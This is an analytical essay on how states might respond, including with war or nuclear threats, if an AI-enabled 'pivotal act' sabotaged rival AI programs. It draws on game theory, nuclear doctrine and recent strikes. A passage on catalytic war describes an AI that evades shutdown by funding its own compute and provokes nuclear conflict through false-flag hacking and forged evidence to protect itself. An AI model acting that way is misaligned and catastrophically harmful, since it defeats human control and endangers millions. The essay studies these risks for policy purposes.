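A victim might use force to punish the attack, so that nobody tries it again and the public sees that the government has responded. It might also use force to prevent the attacker from turning its lead into lasting dominance. Governments usually have both motives, but the two motives lead to different decisions.

If the attacker in Case C apologized and offered to pay for every damaged chip, a victim that wanted punishment might well accept, but the money would do little for one that feared domination, because the attacker would still have the AI and be years ahead.

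Punishment can also wait for better evidence, while prevention gets harder every week if the attacker is pulling ahead. Proof that nobody in the home state's government ordered its lab's attack would remove most of the reason for punishment. It would remove much less of the reason for prevention, because the state might still become dominant with the only advanced AI left on its territory. In some ways an innocent government is even more alarming than a guilty one, because it may not control the AI.

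In Case A, the victim would have only a small loss to punish, and prevention would hardly be a motive unless the victim suspected a long campaign. Case B gives a stronger reason to punish, but a major power can replace 30,000 chips. In Case C, prevention could become the main motive. The surveys mostly measure the desire to punish, so they may underestimate the danger in that case.

### The logic of preventive war

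War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that they can't trust each other to keep to it. A state that is about to become much stronger may sincerely promise to stay moderate, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it can break it, so the other state may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power produce this result in a range of situations.

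In its simplest form, the calculation needs three numbers. Call everything the two countries are competing over 1. A state fights if

*expected share from fighting now − cost of war > expected share later without war.*

Suppose everything at stake is worth 1. A victim that fought now could expect to win half of it but would lose 0.2 through the war itself, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the victim expects to end up with only 0.1 by keeping the peace, it fights. If it would lose 0.45 through war instead, fighting is worth only 0.05, and it accepts the 0.1. With these numbers, the victim fights if its losses from war would be below 0.4.

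Sabotage changes the outcome by lowering the share the victim expects later. The table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Situation | Share from fighting now | Cost of war | Value of fighting | Share later without war | Does it fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | No |
| Its AI program is gone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Its program is gone, but war is costlier | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
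| It can rebuild quickly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| The attacker's AI can also cripple its army | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |

The attack has made peace less attractive to the victim, though the victim is no better at fighting than before. So a nearly bloodless operation could in theory lead to a war that a much bloodier one would not.

If the victim can rebuild quickly, it recovers most of its later share and no longer has a reason to fight. The victim won't know whether it can rebuild in time, however. With these numbers, peace is worth 0.4 if rebuilding succeeds and 0.1 if it fails, so peace beats the 0.3 from fighting only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. Spare chips, backup copies of models and friendly countries with data centers would all raise that chance. But an attacker that meant to stop rival programs for good would have to prevent rebuilding, and the more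 convincingly it did so, the stronger the victim's reason to fight would be.

The danger might not last (see the last row). If the attacker's AI can already disable an army, it is too late for the victim to respond with force. The danger is greatest while the victim's forces still work but its leaders think those forces will soon be disabled.

The attacker could try to avert war with immediate concessions, but these may not be enough if they are short-lived. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 a year for ten years, and fighting would get the victim 0.3 a year, or 3 in total. If the attacker offers everything for the first year, but the victim could hold on to only 0.1 a year after that, the offer is worth 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the victim would still rather fight. The attacker would have to give up something lasting, such as a share of control over the AI.

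Japan in 1941 shows how a measure that killed nobody could lead to war. That summer the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports. Japan had been buying most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. Many of its leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they expected Japan to grow weaker every month, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan could also use force to replace the lost oil, by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Likewise, a country that had lost its chips would have more reason to fight if there were a chip factory it could seize.

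The formula assumes that a state acts like one person who knows all the numbers, and that a war would settle the dispute permanently. But ministers disagree about the numbers, and some would lose their jobs if they admitted that the country had fallen hopelessly behind. A share of 0.5 may also represent an even chance of winning or losing everything, and many leaders would prefer a guaranteed 0.3 to that gamble.

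The harm a war would do to each side is the hardest number to estimate, especially when both have nuclear weapons. In his contribution to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI won't end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. If he is right, all-out war between them will remain enormously destructive however good one side's AI becomes.

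### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They treat it as a political problem and assume for the sake of argument that technical progress continues. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables they consider most important:

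- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work;
- what those would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

One analysis of three scenarios concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The pressure to go to war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first state to build it will stay ahead. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces have more time to respond and less reason to risk war.

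They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That should worry the victims of a pivotal act, since the attacker would have such a monopoly and every attempt to rebuild would threaten it. The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

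But Burdette and Demelash mainly ask what states would do as a rival approached AGI, or as they tried to hold on to it themselves. A victim would be deciding after an attack, when at least two of the four variables have changed in ways that make war more likely. The expected shift in power is larger and faster, because the victim's own program is no longer there to limit it. Conflict also looks more inevitable, because the rival has just attacked. Their low estimate is therefore probably too low for Case C, but that doesn't mean war is likely.

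The other two variables could still deter the victim. Bombing a data center doesn't help much if the attacker has copies of the AI elsewhere, and war with a major power is ruinous even if it goes well.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also make leaders unwilling to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A government that had seen a foreign AI shut down nine data centers in an afternoon would be less uncertain about the size of the danger.

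Burdette and Demelash advise states to spread AI development over many protected data centers, so that attacking a few of them achieves little. A victim that had done this would lose less in a pivotal act and could rebuild faster. But if the attacker's data centers were equally scattered, bombing them would achieve little too, so the victim might give up on force or decide that only a much larger war would work.

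### Answering sabotage with sabotage

Instead of using military force, the victim could weaken a rival that is pulling ahead by sabotaging its AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study when the United States and China would sabotage each other. In the first model, each country chooses once, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their combined outcome is best if both cooperate, but each does better for itself by sabotaging the other.

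The following payoffs are invented to show how this works. The first number in each cell goes to country 1.

| | Country 2 cooperates | Country 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country 2 cooperates, country 1 gets 4 by sabotaging it and 3 by cooperating. If country 2 sabotages, country 1 gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for country 1 either way, and the same is true for country 2. So both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

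Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by letting players punish cheating in the next round. But the threat of punishment depends on both sides expecting later rounds to resemble the current one, and a pivotal act is an attempt to make later rounds different.

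In his final version, the two countries also face shared dangers such as misaligned AI, misuse and the spread of the technology to others, which makes cooperation against that spread possible. Suppose, in the invented payoffs, that every act of sabotage drives the race into dangerous shortcuts and costs both countries 2 points. Restraint is now better whatever the rival does. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the rival is already sabotaging it, joining in yields 1 − 4 = −3, while holding back yields 0 − 2 = −2.

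The model has only two main players, both governments, so it fits Case C poorly. The first game also assumes that the two sides choose only once, at the same time, so neither can retaliate. It is better at explaining why both might begin sabotage than at predicting what a victim would do afterward. Still, it suggests an easily overlooked alternative to war or surrender, since a victim could fight for years by ruining training runs.

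### Sabotage by the side that is behind

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more optimistic about sabotage. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how the United States and China might behave in four phases, from both pursuing it to both having it. Stokes calls his method "informed speculation" and builds no formal model.

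The CNAS report considers whether the country that is behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or hacking. Cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to a passage quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The report also notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centers. Its main recommendation on the subject, more modest than Wilkins's headline, is that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

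The record of cyberattacks supports Stokes's guess about retaliation. But his saboteur is behind its victim, and a pivotal act would come from a country that is ahead, which gives the victim more reason to fight. If fighting is worth 0.3, a leading country that loses a training run and sees its later share fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has no reason to go to war. A country that was already behind, and whose share falls from 0.45 to 0.1, does have a reason.

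Another of Stokes's arguments does apply to a pivotal act. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If the victim's leaders agreed, they could reasonably wait to see what the attacker did with its lead. But that view would be harder to hold if the attacker had just used its AI to shut down every foreign competitor.

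### A limited strike

The preventive-war formula includes only two options, peace and all-out war, but a real government could also bomb a few data centers and stop. The victim might prefer this if it would lose too much in a full-scale war.

For the victim whose losses from war would be 0.45, war is worth 0.05 and peace 0.1. Suppose a limited strike would slow the attacker enough to raise the victim's later share to 0.3, with losses of 0.1. If the fighting stops there, the strike is worth 0.2, which is better than peace or war. A risk of full-scale war lowers that value, but the strike remains better than doing nothing until the risk reaches two-thirds.

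Now suppose all-out war could become nuclear and would be worth −1 to the victim, far worse than domination. The strike is then better than peace only if the chance of all-out war is below about 8%. Within days of an attack they had failed to foresee, the victim's leaders would have to be confident that they could stop the conflict after the first exchange.

Even a small risk of escalation could therefore rule out a strike, but only if leaders notice it and estimate it honestly. They might persuade themselves that firing a few missiles at computers in an empty building at night would not count as starting a war, just as the people who launched the original operation may have persuaded themselves about their own actions.

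## Could the conflict become nuclear?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no government has answered a cyberattack with one. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI programs, are both nuclear powers, and several governments have deliberately left open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack.

### What governments have said

A nuclear doctrine is a government's public account of when it might use nuclear weapons. Governments write doctrines partly to frighten their enemies, so a doctrine is weak evidence of what a leader would do, but better evidence of which targets the government wants others to leave alone.

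In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The full wording, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative reproduces, covers attacks on civilians or infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems and the sensors that warn of an attack. The Biden administration kept a similar option in 2022.

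Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that this administration would not formally review its nuclear posture (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). He called the first-term policy on when to use nuclear weapons "very good". In August, he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that the policy would not change (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

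However, the plans for carrying out the policy are changing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a new emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Correll says having more of them would make enemies less likely to consider using their own. It might also make a president more willing to use one after a devastating non-nuclear attack.

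Russia loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The current doctrine (Russian Federation, 2024) requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Savenko (2026) notes in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия* that the doctrine gives no numerical scale for deciding what is critical.

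That condition applies to attacks with "conventional weapons", and it is unclear whether malware counts as one. A condition that fits an AI operation better covers enemy "actions" that affect critical state or military infrastructure, if losing that infrastructure would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia also treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by all of it, so it could blame all of NATO for the actions of a lab in one member state. The 2024 text remains in force, although the Swedish defense research agency FOI concluded in October 2026 that Russia may need to rethink its nuclear strategy (Delaryd, 2026, *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl*).

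China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", a pledge its government repeated in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). American officials are skeptical. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military said Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces.

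China is also improving its early warning and its ability to respond quickly. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports an American intelligence claim that a third of the silos at China's new bases contain missiles. A country can keep a promise of no first use and still plan to launch when it detects incoming missiles, but it then depends on the warning being correct.

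Britain and France have vaguer policies. The NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints France's policy of deterring any aggression by a state against the country's "vital interests", whatever form it takes. France has never defined those interests. Because the policy refers to states, it wouldn't obviously cover an attack by a private lab. Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense. It promises not to use them against most countries without nuclear weapons, but says it might review that promise if emerging technologies could do harm comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

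| Victim | Case A: spoiled training run | Case B: 30,000 chips and 12 deaths | Case C: nine sites disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | It was an attack on infrastructure, but hardly "extreme circumstances" | Possibly, if the economic damage was enormous |
| Russia | No | Only if the chips or the blackout affected its nuclear forces | The same, unless it saw a critical threat to its sovereignty |
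| China | No | No | No |
| France | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Possibly, if a state was responsible |
| Britain | No | Very unlikely | Only if the country's survival seemed to be in danger |

None of these policies requires a government to use nuclear weapons or would stop a desperate government from using them. On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable.

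### A threat to force a halt

Suppose a nuclear-armed victim in Case C can't hack the AI and doesn't know where to bomb it. Its president puts nuclear forces on alert and gives the lab's home state 72 hours to shut the AI down. The home state refuses, or tries and fails. The president must then back down or escalate, for example by moving warheads to bombers. The last step before a larger war might be a single nuclear explosion in a remote place. French doctrine allows for one such "warning" strike.

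In an essay for RAND, Fearon compares such a confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side willing to run the higher risk wins, even if its army is weaker. Suppose each country would lose 10 in a nuclear war, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 1. If the victim would lose 0.3 by giving in, it should accept up to a 3% risk of war, because 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. If the attacker would lose only 0.1 by switching off its AI, it should stop bidding at 1%.

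So a victim that has fallen far behind could still win. But an attacker that sincerely believes rival AI programs will kill everyone would lose far more than 0.1 by giving in, and might accept almost any risk of a war that some people would survive. Threats also work poorly against a government that can't control its own lab.

Nuclear threats have a mixed record. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin threatened anyone who interfered and raised the readiness of his nuclear forces. Podvig (2026) recounts in *The limits of nuclear threats* that the UN General Assembly deplored the decision. Russian officials soon denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to the conditions for nuclear use in their doctrine. The threats may still have helped keep NATO troops out of the war.

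A victim in Case C would have a harder task, because it would be trying to make a rival give up something it already had. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 such demands in a 2017 book and found that countries with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others. However, the stakes in Case C might be higher than in most of those disputes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless AI research. But they add that either might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

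### Damage to nuclear systems that nobody intended

The operation could also affect nuclear forces by accident. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, called this problem entanglement in 2018, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also help shoot down conventional ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy might attack such systems for purely conventional reasons, and the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming.

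*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network's structure affects the danger. If a few central computers handle most of the information, they make a tempting target. Accidents also become more likely when nuclear systems are entangled with other systems. The paper describes cyberattacks that make people distrust their data as the most dangerous kind. According to a Nuclear Threat Initiative report, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board raised a similar worry in 2013. The report warns that commanders could receive false warnings or lose trust in their control of nuclear forces.

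In Case B, the trouble could develop like this:

1. The blackout reaches a radar station that watches for missiles. Its backup generator fails, and the screens go dark for 20 minutes.
2. The air force has been using some of the destroyed chips to analyze satellite images, so its generals also lose part of their view of the attacker's bases.
3. Investigators find the same malware on a computer that handles messages to nuclear forces. It may only have been mapping the network, but spying and sabotage both begin with a break-in and can look identical.
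4. As a precaution, the victim sends submarines to sea and moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons.
5. The attacker's satellites detect the movement. The attacker raises its own alert level, and the victim takes this as confirmation of its fears.

Neither side has decided to use a nuclear weapon, but both have made it harder to handle the next false alarm calmly.

The attacker would have trouble avoiding the computers that nuclear forces use, because governments keep secret which ones they are. A pivotal act makes this harder still, because some of the hidden AI programs it has to reach may be on military networks.

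The attacker could tell the victim that its nuclear systems are safe, but the victim would want proof. Providing it might require the attacker to reveal which systems its AI had entered, and the victim could then lock the AI out. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points to this kind of problem when it warns that cyber operations against nuclear command give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power.

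### Fear of being disarmed

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If the victim's leaders thought that the AI would soon destroy or disable their nuclear weapons, they might consider using some while they still could.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways a superintelligence might end second-strike capability. It could make the ocean "transparent" by locating submarines, find truck-mounted missiles, or design a defense that stops any missiles left after a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* adds that autonomous weapons could attack command centers very quickly.

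Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat all of this. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together under real conditions. The defender could add decoys and choose its movements at random, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict from the information it had. Submarines could hide in lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. A country worried about hacking could isolate its nuclear computers more strictly and use codes printed on paper.

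Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't rule out nuclear retaliation, because a country could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance. Doing so might well preserve deterrence, but it would be terrifying.

Arithmetic supports Fearon's point about complexity. If a country has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, one launcher survives. But this assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. An attacker could disable all the launchers at once by exploiting a software flaw they share, and a very capable AI would look for such a flaw.

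Fearon's defenses would also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that construction of the first submarine in America's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take ten years. An AI that speeds up research could find new weaknesses faster than that. The attacker would also need to build hardware, such as sensors to track submarines, but a cyberattack needs much less of it. A government could at least print new codes and scatter its missiles within days.

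Rendall and colleagues mention a more basic doubt, that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that policy becomes impossible to discuss if the AI can do anything. He admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller problems.

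I find Fearon's argument convincing for a country that has prepared, at least against an AI that still needs ships, sensors and missiles. It is less reassuring about the first weeks after a surprise, when the victim must face the attacker's new AI with its old defenses.

### How sure would an attacker need to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula for when a first nuclear strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys every weapon the enemy could retaliate with, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the up-front cost. The attacker breaks even when

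*πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0*, so *V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*.

The table uses invented values of 100 for the damage and 1 for the cost.

| Chance of disarming the enemy | How much winning must be worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

To justify an operation with a 50% chance of success, winning must be worth slightly more than the damage from retaliation. At 99%, winning need only be worth about a fiftieth of that damage. The difference between 90% and 99% therefore matters a great deal, but no general could tell those odds apart for an operation that nobody has tried. An overconfident AI adviser could make a reckless strike look sensible.

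The paper contrasts this nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, where it assumes the loser can't retaliate. Fearon argues against that assumption.

### Fear without good reason

A victim can act on a mistaken belief about the danger it faces. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns there that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that frightened nuclear powers will take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

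A war game gives some evidence that fear does not lead straight to a nuclear strike. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The game had four versions, which varied whether the country's own nuclear command was vulnerable to hacking and whether the country could hack its rival's. This separated the effect of fear from the effect of having a cyber weapon.

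Schneider and colleagues found that players who feared for their own systems showed no immediate incentive to strike first. The bigger danger came from players who had a way into the rival's nuclear command, because their confidence drew them toward more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Vulnerability had the subtler effect of encouraging some players to let subordinates or machines make launch decisions. In May 2026 the United States repeated its pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

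If real leaders behave like the players in the game, the attacker may be more dangerous than the victim. A government whose AI has just disabled nine data centers could easily become overconfident about what else it can do. But the players had not just seen an AI defeat their country's best defenses, so a real victim might be more frightened than any of them were.

American policy could also ease or worsen a rival's fears. According to an NBC News report cited by the Arms Control Association, the planned guidance will put less emphasis on destroying or disabling enemy nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Colby has said that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. This would reassure Beijing less if it had just lost its AI program.

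### If the victim couldn't retaliate, or only partly

An attacker that expected nuclear retaliation might try to disable the victim's nuclear forces in the same operation. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* outlines a worst case in which a state hacks its rival's nuclear command, makes the weapons unusable and uses its "temporary monopoly of power" to coerce the rival. It describes China as especially exposed because its arsenal is limited, though that arsenal has been growing quickly.

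The monopoly might not last long. Fearon points out that the victim could eventually restore its communications, so an attacker that wanted to remove the threat permanently would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. If the attacker expected repairs to take 48 hours, it would have that long to decide whether to start a much larger war. The victim's leaders would know this, and would be least able to reassure anyone or negotiate while their communications were down.

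Cutting a state's communications doesn't reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, often called the "dead hand", to order a launch after its leaders had been killed. With arrangements like these, losing contact with the capital could contribute to a decision to fire.

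Disabling only part of the victim's nuclear arsenal would be extremely dangerous. Suppose the victim has 300 nuclear warheads ready for use and the AI disables 95% of them. The remaining 15 could still destroy 15 cities. The attack would also have confirmed the victim's fears, and its leaders may expect to lose the last 15 in the next one. Keeping those weapons as a deterrent would usually be wiser than launching them, but the leaders would have to trust that the weapons would still work the next day.

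### The attack on Russia's bombers

One recent attack damaged a country's nuclear forces without provoking a nuclear response. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia. The drones struck four air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

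Russia could have argued that the bomber attack met its conditions for nuclear use, because the bombers are part of its nuclear forces. It could have made a similar argument in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Russia responded to the bomber attack with conventional weapons, firing more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine on the night of June 5. Putin had said the month before that he had seen no need for nuclear weapons in the war. In October 2026, according to Savenko, he again urged avoiding their use.

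This is good evidence that leaders don't automatically follow the most alarming reading of their own doctrine, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a pivotal act. Russia still had the land-based missiles and submarines it mainly relies on for retaliation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack could not have been the start of a nuclear first strike. Russia also knew who was responsible, since Ukraine claimed the attack the same day. In addition, Russia had been using some of the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

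In Case C, the victim might face a nuclear-armed rival, have no idea how far the AI had spread, and expect the damage to grow. Russia lost some aircraft in the drone attack, but it had little reason to think it would be defenseless in a month.

### A war that somebody else starts

A catalytic war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately starts. Strategists traditionally imagined the third party as a small nuclear-armed state, an ally in trouble or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that it could be an AI that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing, so that no lab can simply switch it off.

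An AI could cause a nuclear war without having access to nuclear weapons or wanting a war. In the example closest to a pivotal act, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate AI, and their measures threaten the computers the AI runs on. The AI creates a crisis to distract them, perhaps by hacking one country and leaving clues that point to the other. The victim retaliates against the wrong country, which knows it is innocent and so sees the accusation as an excuse for aggression.

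Panda also describes slower methods. The AI might spend years posing online as a reliable amateur analyst of one country's missiles. In a crisis, it could publish fake evidence that the country had moved warheads to a forward base. It might also forge messages between governments or pay criminals to start fighting on a disputed border. Even if investigators discovered the AI, a frightened government might believe a rival was controlling it.

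People have caught false warnings before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. An AI trying to deceive him could have learned from books on nuclear strategy that he would expect a larger attack, and reported 500 missiles.

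No AI is known to have tried anything like this, and some of Panda's examples depend on intelligence agencies failing to use equally capable AI to check the evidence. But a pivotal act would make the deception easier, because after Case C the victims would already be looking for someone to blame and expecting another attack. A third party would then have to forge much less evidence than in peacetime.

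## Would fear of retaliation prevent the operation, and could the response be kept limited?

Anyone planning to shut down every rival AI program would presumably wonder what the rivals' governments might do afterward. If the planners expected to be caught and badly hurt, they might give up. For this kind of deterrence to work, the following has to be true:

*chance of being identified and punished × harm from the punishment > chance of success × gain from success.*

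Suppose a government thinks its operation has a 30% chance of success and would bring a benefit of 10 if it worked, so the expected benefit is 3. If it also sees a 50% chance of a punishment that would do it 8 units of harm, the expected harm is 4, and it should not launch the operation. If the chance of punishment is only 20%, the expected harm falls to 1.6, and it should go ahead.

All of these numbers are the attacker's own estimates. A victim that fully intends to retaliate but has never said so may deter nobody.

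### Attackers who might not be deterred

An attacker who believes that the alternative is human extinction is the hardest to deter. Suppose the attacker rates the harm from extinction at 1,000 on the same scale, and puts its probability at 50% if rival programs continue and 10% if the operation stops them. Success is then worth 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, and a 30% chance of success is worth 120. Retaliation that did the attacker 100 in harm would not be enough to deter it, even if retaliation were certain.

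But this calculation leaves out what happens if the operation fails. The surviving programs might speed up and skip safety tests, and retaliation might destroy the most careful lab. Suppose failure would raise the probability of extinction from 50% to 70%. The operation then has a 30% chance of lowering the risk by 40 percentage points and a 70% chance of raising it by 20. On average the risk goes up by 2 points, so the attacker should hold back even if nobody would retaliate. With these numbers, the operation makes sense only if its chance of success is above one in three. It may therefore be easier to deter such an attacker by convincing it that the plan won't work than by threatening retaliation.

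An attacker that expects to disarm the victim will also discount the threat of retaliation. If it sees an 80% chance of being identified but only a 10% chance that the victim could still hit back, it will put the chance of punishment at 8%.

A private lab might expect its home state to bear most of the punishment. Its executives would risk prison and the loss of their company, while sanctions or missiles would hurt millions of people who had no say in the decision. The home government has much more reason to fear retaliation, and it can license labs, inspect them and jail people. Foreign governments could encourage it to use these powers by warning that they will hold it responsible for its labs. They should also promise a milder response if it shuts the lab down and hands over the logs, because a government that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to help.

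If an AI exceeds its orders, nobody weighs the costs and benefits of attacking. Fear of retaliation can then affect only earlier decisions, such as whether to test a hacking agent on a machine that might be able to reach the internet.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI capable of a pivotal act, so the threat would not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation and should try to make it more stable. Their argument requires that states can see a rival's bid for dominance, can sabotage it, and will risk doing so.

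Critics have disputed all three claims. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025.

#### Could a state see the bid coming?

A state needs to know which projects are dangerous, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that states often won't. Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than American companies were spending, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

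A state might also wrongly conclude that a rival is racing to superintelligence. Washington might do so if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service. Spying adds to the tension because a state that can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the technology too, which gives the rival a good reason to hide everything.

False alarms could be common even if the spies are good. Suppose an agency judges 12 foreign programs every month for five years and wrongly raises the alarm 2% of the time. It would make 720 judgments and raise about 14 false alarms. Many would probably concern the same few programs, so there would be fewer separate scares, but a single scare might be enough to start a conflict.

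RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that nobody can tell when the critical moment has arrived. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, advancing faster in some fields than in others.

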